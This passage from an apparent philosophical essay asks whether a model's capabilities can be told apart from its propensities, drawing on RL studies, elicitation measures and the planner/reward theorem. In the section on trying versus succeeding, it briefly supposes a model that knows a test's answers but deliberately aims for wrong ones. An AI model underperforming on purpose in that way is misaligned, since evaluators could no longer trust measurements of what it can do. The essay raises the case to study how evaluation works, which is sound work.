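With q = 0.7 and r = 0.98, the model succeeds 2.3% of the time. If training raises q to 0.98 and leaves r unchanged, it succeeds 67% of the time. Pass@256 was already above 99% before the training, so someone who looked only at large k would conclude that training had added nothing. The formula also gives the same results if we swap q and r, so a pass@k curve can't show whether a model fails because it chooses badly or because it executes badly.

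The same tendency counts as a propensity when we consider a single step and as part of a capability when we consider the whole problem. Each step also breaks down into smaller ones. Adding two numbers, for example, involves choosing to carry a digit. This continues down to the single token, where the output distribution gives one probability rather than separate probabilities for choosing and executing. One might therefore conclude that the distinction between capability and propensity no longer holds.

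But a propensity can be part of a capability and still differ from the other parts. A surgeon's habit of counting her instruments before she closes a wound is a propensity, and it is part of what makes her competent. She could lose either the habit or her dexterity and keep the other. If choosing and executing can also change separately in a model, the distinction between propensity and capability still holds within the larger capability.

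Krishnamurthy and colleagues provide evidence that they can. Some of their arithmetic problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. One model learned both methods but picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning soon taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on long problems rose from 47% to 96%. Most of the early gain came from choosing the right method more often, and the model kept getting better at carrying out the methods after its choices had settled.

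Another model had learned only to work backwards, so it had no choice of method. Reinforcement learning on long problems raised its accuracy from 39% to 96% on the type of problem that suits working backwards, and left it at about 12% on the other type. Training improved only its execution. When the researchers used only short problems for reinforcement learning, the model with two methods improved from 47% to 60%, while models with one method got slightly worse. They infer that short problems taught the two-method model to choose better but not to execute better. Together, these results are close to a double dissociation in what models learn. But the researchers identified the methods from the text of the solutions, so the results don't show that choosing and executing happen in different parts of the network.

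"Knowing when" also covers both how often a model backtracks and how well it detects mistakes, and only the first is clearly a propensity. Suppose a model backtracks after 10% of its sound steps and 10% of its mistaken ones. Training that raises both figures to 50% makes it backtrack more often but no more selectively. Training that changes them to 5% and 80% teaches it to tell mistakes from sound steps. The overall rate behaves like a propensity in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' sense, since too much backtracking is as harmful as too little. The ability to detect mistakes behaves like a capability, since more of it never hurts and it depends on how hard the mistakes are to spot, which Voudouris and colleagues call a demand.

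Adding "To" to a prompt changes a general habit, whereas the hybrid borrows the trained model's ability to judge each situation. In Countdown, recognising that A/B + C fits a particular set of numbers nearly solves the puzzle, so a model that learns when to use the pattern has gained a capability. Even if reinforcement learning teaches models when to reason, it may therefore also be teaching them new capabilities.

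Large capabilities, then, seem to be built from smaller capabilities and propensities. Propensities can also contain capabilities, since a model can't reliably refuse harmful requests unless it can recognise them. So a network is less likely to have a single boundary between all its capabilities and all its propensities. A mechanism that chooses reasoning steps, for example, would belong on both sides. The network could still have many smaller boundaries, each between a particular skill and whatever controls its use.

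### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these studies have at most 32 billion weights, and many have fewer than two billion. Most tests use mathematics or artificial puzzles, and the training runs are short. None of the studies examines the most capable systems of late 2026.

Some of the lessons should hold for models of any size. For example, an algorithm that learns by comparing attempts at the same problem gets no signal when every attempt fails. The experiments also show that reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate without widening the range of problems it solves, and that in other conditions it can lead the model to combine skills in new ways. A larger model has more skills to combine and succeeds more often by chance, so it may well spend more of its training in the conditions that lead to new combinations.

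The results don't establish a limit for frontier systems. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems its base model can't, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that prolonged training on hard problems appears to produce new capabilities. Repeatedly making existing behaviour more frequent might be enough to do this. Suppose a problem requires two unusual ideas, and the base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having each, so its chance of having both is about 1 in a million. If earlier rounds of training, on problems that need only one of the ideas, raise each probability to 0.9, the chance of having both becomes 81%. Each round only made existing behaviour more frequent, but the final model regularly solves a problem that its base model would almost never have solved. A researcher would need to draw about three million samples from the base model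 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

The hybrid experiment is also hard to extend because it requires the activations of both the base model and the trained one, which outside researchers can't obtain when the weights are secret. If developers ran it themselves, the result might still be hard to interpret, because they often combine reinforcement learning with training on written reasoning. QwQ-32B had both, and its hybrid recovered only about 20% of the gap, much closer to the results for distilled models than to those for models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

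## Whether the distinction depends on the observer

Two researchers can disagree about whether the same training run gave a model a new capability or strengthened a propensity it already had. If they agree about every measurement, their disagreement might seem to come from them rather than from the model, but people may mean quite different things when they say that a distinction "depends on the observer".

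People who say the distinction depends on the observer may mean that it is relative to a quantity that someone has to state. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Her speed is undefined until someone names a reference point, but after that everyone who measures carefully gets the same answer, regardless of what they want.

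People who say the distinction depends on the observer may mean that it holds only given someone's choices or interests. For example, a dandelion is a weed to a gardener who wants a plain lawn but a crop to a farmer who sells the leaves for salad, and examining the plant won't show which it is.

Or they may mean that there is no fact of the matter. Nobody can find out how many hairs Hamlet had, because Shakespeare didn't say and nothing else could settle it. If capability and propensity were like this, there might be no answer to which of them a training run had changed, even for someone who knew everything about the network, the tests and people's purposes.

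Saying that a network has no internal division between capability and propensity is different from saying that there is no fact about whether it has one. If one undivided mechanism produces both a model's ability to use French and its habit of answering in English, the lack of a division is a fact about that network, and researchers could discover it or get it wrong.

### Sorting the outputs

An evaluator tests a capability by sorting a model's outputs into successes and failures and counting each group, and might test a propensity the same way, by sorting outputs into polite and rude ones. A capability test therefore looks like a propensity test in which one of the groups is called "success". If so, the distinction between capability and propensity may exist only in how people sort the outputs.

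This argument shows only that a result depends on the stated rule for sorting outputs. It doesn't show that the result depends on the evaluator, because two evaluators who apply the same rule to the same outputs will get the same counts. The tests also differ in more than how they sort outputs, because the capability test looks for suitable conditions while the propensity test samples ordinary ones.

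Some ways of sorting also fit the causes of behaviour better than others. Suppose a model gives a true answer only if it knows the answer and reports it honestly. It knows 60% of the answers and is honest 95% of the time, so 57% of its replies are true. Its successor knows 90% and is equally honest, so 85.5% are true. An evaluator who sorts replies into true and false might report that the successor has a stronger propensity to tell the truth, although only its knowledge has changed.

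A better experiment would vary the situation. Making the questions more obscure should reveal gaps in knowledge, and giving the model a reason to lie should reveal dishonesty. Classifying features of a situation as demands or incentives is meant to allow such tests. Voudouris and colleagues add that dispositions are defined relative to the features that causally drive the behaviour. Which features change the outputs doesn't depend on how evaluators sort those outputs.

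### How large a budget

Suppose a base model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and training raises this to 90%. An evaluator who allows one attempt will conclude that training created a capability. Another, who allows 256 attempts and can check each answer, will conclude that the base model could already solve the problem and that training made it more likely to do so. The evaluators agree about every probability and disagree only because neither conclusion specifies the number of attempts.

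Vergara-Browne and colleagues give a definition that leaves nothing out. A model with weights θ is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task T if some program of at most b bits, with free use of the model, reaches a score of δ:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b

For example, the larger Olmo3 model is (5,000 bits, 70%)-adaptable to grade-school maths problems, meaning that a program of at most 5,000 bits can get it to score at least 70%. For a target of 78%, the reported program is over 200 times as long. Asking whether the model "has" the capability without giving a length and a score is therefore like asking how fast a passenger is moving without giving a frame of reference.

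The number of bits also depends on other choices. A program's length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be enormous for an odd enough language. Donoway and colleagues use excess description length, which measures how much useful information a model absorbs from training data. This measure depends on the training algorithm, which they call "not a defect but a feature" because some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others.

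Their measure also depends on which contexts it is averaged over. Suppose a model learns a rule that reduces its surprise by one bit on each question about Korean grammar. The same rule reduces average surprise by 0.01 bits per question if 1% of the test questions are about Korean grammar, and by one bit if all of them are.

Anyone who fixes the language, the algorithm and the test questions can still check the results, so they are not a matter of taste. There is also some evidence that the line between eliciting a capability and teaching one is more than a threshold evaluators chose on a smooth scale. According to Donoway and colleagues, each extra example adds less useful information than the one before when training elicits a capability, but the amount per example may rise at first when training teaches a new one.

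They explain the rise with a model in which a task involves many separate concepts and each example covers one of them, chosen at random. With n concepts, the expected number of examples needed to meet every concept at least once is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which is about 519 for 100 concepts. Until the model has met most of them, it can't deal reliably with new questions, so the examples that complete the set are especially valuable. A model that already has all the concepts only needs to find out which of its skills to use. *Bits That Count* reports that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

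Donoway and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with training a small set of added weights. The small set began to do worse than full fine-tuning once it had to hold more than roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight when eliciting a capability, but only above about 1 bit per weight when teaching one. An evaluator could put the threshold between eliciting and teaching almost anywhere in this gap and still classify the clear cases the same way.

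Some cases are unclear, however. Learning the required answer format produces an early burst of progress, which can hide the pattern. First teaching a model a related skill can also move a task most of the way across the gap. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the share of performance recovered follows a smooth logistic curve as the number of trained weights grows, so there is no jump at which to draw a line. Even so, the model and the task determine where the curve rises, not the evaluator.

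When people say that a model "can" do something without stating the budget, what they mean depends on their interests. A security agency that says a model can find flaws in software may be thinking of a well-funded attacker who makes a million attempts, while a customer who says the same thing probably has one attempt in mind. The claim is therefore observer-relative, much as "the station is nearby" means one thing to a driver and another to someone on foot, even though the distance is the same for both.

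### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin call their choice to identify a model with its weights and architecture "largely conventional". They think the best convention is the one that serves the aims of model evaluation, and they propose the fixed-point perspective as a guide. On this view, it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and as a background condition if evaluators vary it.

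This matters because companies surround their networks with other software. They may filter the user's requests and the model's replies, insert hidden instructions, or connect the network to a program that runs the code it writes. When the combined system is complex enough, for instance because it chains many calls to the network, Harding and Sharadin think it is appropriate to treat it as a new model with a different architecture.

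What a model is capable of can depend on where the observer draws the boundary around it. Suppose a company adds a filter that deletes any reply in French. If the observer treats the filter as a background condition, the model can still write French, because it does so whenever someone turns the filter off. If the observer treats the filter as part of the model, the model lacks the capability, because no prompt will produce French. The same problem arises for propensity when a hidden instruction tells the model to answer in English, since the habit belongs to the model only if the instruction counts as part of it.

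The reply is that each boundary picks out a different object. About nine million people live in Greater London and only around ten thousand in the City of London, the small district at its centre. Someone who asks for the population of "London" has to say which they mean, but the person counting doesn't decide how many people live there. Harding and Sharadin's point therefore supports the view that the distinction is relative to a stated boundary. People's interests guide which boundary they choose but don't affect what is true of the object inside it.

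How people define "model" also doesn't change how a system is divided. In the filter example, the network produces the French and a separate program controls whether the user sees it. An engineer can replace either one without changing the other, whether or not people call the filter part of the model. If the network itself has no such division, counting the filter as part of the model won't create one inside the network.

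### Many explanations of one behaviour

A more radical argument begins with the problem of working out what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. Its reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much the agent wants to take it. Its planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if

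p(R) = π

People make systematic mistakes, so an observer can't assume that the planner is rational. The observer has to infer both parts at once.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, an observer who already knows the whole policy. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore places no limit on what an agent might want.

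Consider an agent that always goes left at a junction. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational seeker of left | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| An anti-rational seeker of right | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| A fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Goes left whatever the rewards |

Simplicity barely separates the three pairs in the table, although most people would pick the rational seeker of left and might defend it as the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and its reward function, an idea that task complexity adapts. Applying the planner to the reward function generates the policy, so no pair that explains a policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs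 needs only a few instructions on top of the policy, so all three are close to the simplest explanations possible. The same construction works for any policy, including a human's.

They also conjecture that the intended pair, the one people would consider a reasonable account of someone's wants and mistakes, is considerably more complex because it would have to contain many details about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which behaviour is rational also vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person from moment to moment.

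This part of the argument is much weaker than the theorem. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the intended pair could be complicated without being more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. That program might first represent what a person wants and then plan how to get it.

Even then, simplicity would struggle to tell wanting something from wanting to avoid it. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its opposite. Then

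−p(−R) = p(R)

so reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. A strict rule could still prefer whichever version is a few symbols shorter, but which one that is may depend on the programming language.

If an assistant pursues a reward function merely because it fits someone's behaviour, nothing in that behaviour rules out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share such assumptions. If behaviour is the only evidence, the split between planner and reward is therefore relative to the observer at best. Someone who thinks there is nothing to an agent beyond its behaviour could go further and say that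 there is no fact of the matter.

### How far planner and reward match capability and propensity

A planner and a reward function correspond only loosely to capabilities and propensities. The planner resembles a set of capabilities because it governs how well an agent gets what it wants, and the reward function resembles a set of propensities because it governs what the agent pursues. But the planner also contains the agent's biases, and some of these are propensities, such as a tendency to pay more after seeing a large number.

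A bigger difference is that capability and propensity are defined by how probable a behaviour is under certain conditions, and those probabilities are part of the policy. Someone who knew a language model's output distribution for every prompt could calculate both after fixing the tasks, the standard of success and the relevant conditions, and the choice of planner and reward function would not change either number.

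The theorem is a stronger objection to separating trying from succeeding. If a model does something 49% of the time, it might try every time and succeed 49% of the time, or try half the time and succeed in 98% of those attempts. Suppose a model gets all 100 questions on a true-or-false test wrong. The chance of doing this by guessing is less than one in 10³⁰. The model may know the answers and aim for the wrong ones, in which case it has the knowledge to pass but no propensity to use it that way. Or it may aim for the right answers but have every fact reversed. Both explanations give the same score, just as a rational agent that wants to go left and an anti-rational agent that wants to go right make the same turn.

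Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts won't distinguish between these explanations, because the model's answers change with the questions under both. Further conversation with the model might make one explanation far more plausible, but an ingenious enough combination of planner and reward function could also fit the new replies.

### What happens when someone opens the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything the agent would do but never looks inside it. Researchers who study neural networks can look inside and change what they find. Suppose three agents contain the mechanisms in the table above, with the rewards stored as numbers that a researcher can edit:

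| Agent | No change | Swap the two numbers | Add 2 to the number for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational seeker of left | Left | Right | Left |
| Anti-rational seeker of right | Left | Right | Right |
| Fixed rule | Left | Left | Left |

Swapping the numbers distinguishes the fixed-rule agent from the other two. Adding 2 to the number for left distinguishes those two, because one favors high numbers and the other avoids them. Like the gated, empty and blended toy networks, the agents behave identically until someone intervenes.

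The intervention still doesn't settle whether the agent's stored numbers are rewards or costs. An engineer could describe the anti-rational agent, which chooses the lowest reward, as a perfectly rational agent that chooses the lowest cost, and both descriptions would fit the same mechanism. To justify calling the numbers rewards, a researcher would need to find other parts of the agent that treat high values as good, such as a learning process that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to them. If there are none, the choice between "reward" and "cost" may be only a convention, like calling an electron's charge negative.

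Even complete knowledge of a mechanism may not settle how to label its parts. A researcher could label nearly the whole agent "planner" and a single wire passing through it "reward". This is a good reason not to trust labels alone, but it is less of a problem for capability and propensity if each label has to pass a test. One test for propensity is whether changing a part makes the model attempt a task more or less often without changing how often it succeeds when it tries. Although people choose the test, the result depends on the network.

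Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what researchers can learn from a network's behaviour, but it doesn't rule out learning more by editing the network. The limit matters most to people who can use a model only through a company's website.

### What people's interests contribute

In *Social Ontology* (2006), the philosopher John Searle calls features of the world observer-independent if they exist independently of us, such as mass, the chemical bond and photosynthesis, and observer-relative if their existence depends on us. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* quotes his example of a screwdriver. The object has its physical features whatever anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one.

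Observer-relative facts need not be matters of opinion. Searle holds that facts which exist only because people collectively accept them can still be objective, so a person who denies one is mistaken. A banknote, for example, doesn't stop being money because one shopper decides it is just paper.

Many of the terms used to evaluate models are observer-relative in Searle's sense. A string of tokens is a correct French translation only because French speakers use words as they do, and a reply is polite only by someone's standards. If nobody had ever spoken French, a network with the same weights could produce the same tokens, but it would not have the capability to write French.

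People decide which of a network's outputs count as French, but their decision doesn't affect whether the network has one mechanism for producing those outputs and another for choosing when to produce them. The same reasoning applies to a screwdriver. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* calls the claim that being a screwdriver is an observer-relative feature "either false or trivial". The claim is trivial if it means only that people made the tool for a purpose, and false if it means that the tool's power to turn a screw depends on how people regard it. Designers chose the tool's shape and size deliberately, but it is those physical properties that help it turn the screw.

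Interests more directly affect how reliable a model must be before people say it "can" do something. Harding and Sharadin observe that for harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts. If the task is translation, people will say the model can't translate. But if the task is giving working instructions for a weapon, and the model receives a million such requests, it will supply them about 1,000 times, and a regulator would have good reason to say it can give such instructions.

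This is the clearest case in which the line depends on the observer, because the same probability counts as a capability for one purpose and not for another. Only the cut-off changes with the purpose, however. Similarly, how much harm a substance must do, and at what dose, to be called a poison depends on what people want to avoid, but the curve relating dose to harm doesn't. A report that gives the model's success rate at each number of attempts lets readers apply their own cut-offs.

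### Patterns and mechanisms

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues for what he calls a mild and intermediate sort of realism, on which a description can be both useful to someone and true of the world. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. No part of a chair is its centre of gravity, but the chair has one, and knowing where it is helps predict whether the chair will tip over.

Dennett illustrates his view with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program drew the same row of black squares every time and then added different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If there is a shorter way to describe the picture exactly, the picture contains a real pattern. Suppose the noise reverses each dot with probability q. By a standard result in information theory, the average number of bits needed to record the errors is at least

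900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

which gives the following figures, apart from the few bits needed to describe the squares:

| Noise | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% noise, nothing is left of the squares, and no description is shorter than the full list of dots. In the other pictures, a shorter description exists whether or not anyone notices it. A person's interests affect which description they use. With 10% noise, someone who can tolerate about 90 wrong dots can say "a row of black squares", while someone who needs every dot has to record the errors too.

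The description "It can write French but answers in English unless asked" summarises a model's behaviour over a vast number of prompts in ten words, and it is accurate for most of them. A single figure for how often the model writes French would be just as short, but it wouldn't help anyone predict which prompts produce French. People may have looked for this two-part pattern because they care about both what a model could do and what it will do, but their interest doesn't make the pattern any less real.

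Critics reply that this counts too many patterns as real, because there are infinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise. Others have tried to make the standard more exact. The philosopher Martínez and a co-author derive one from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another as input. Still, a pattern in behaviour doesn't establish a division inside the network. The gated and blended toy networks behave identically, so they share every behavioural pattern, but only the gated network keeps its gate and its answer in separate units.

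Craver's argument that researchers' interests help set the boundaries of mechanisms applies more directly to the network itself. To explain how a heart pumps blood, a physiologist will mention the muscle and the valves but ignore the sounds they make. To explain those sounds, the physiologist will concentrate on the closing of the valves. Neither account gives the one correct list of the heart's parts. Similarly, a researcher explaining how a model writes French and another explaining why it answers in English may draw different boundaries inside the same network.

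The boundary of each mechanism therefore depends partly on which phenomenon the observer chooses to explain. But once both phenomena have been chosen, researchers still have to discover how much their mechanisms overlap. Hanna and colleagues, for example, chose the language tasks and the threshold for their circuits, but they had to run the experiment to find out how little the circuits overlapped.

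There may be no exact overlap below which two mechanisms count as "separate", just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man counts as bald. The claim that there is no fact of the matter therefore has some truth, but only for borderline cases. Everyone could tell whether the mechanisms were separate if the overlap were 0 or 1, and everyone could see that they were more separate in a network with an overlap of 0.1 than in one with an overlap of 0.9.
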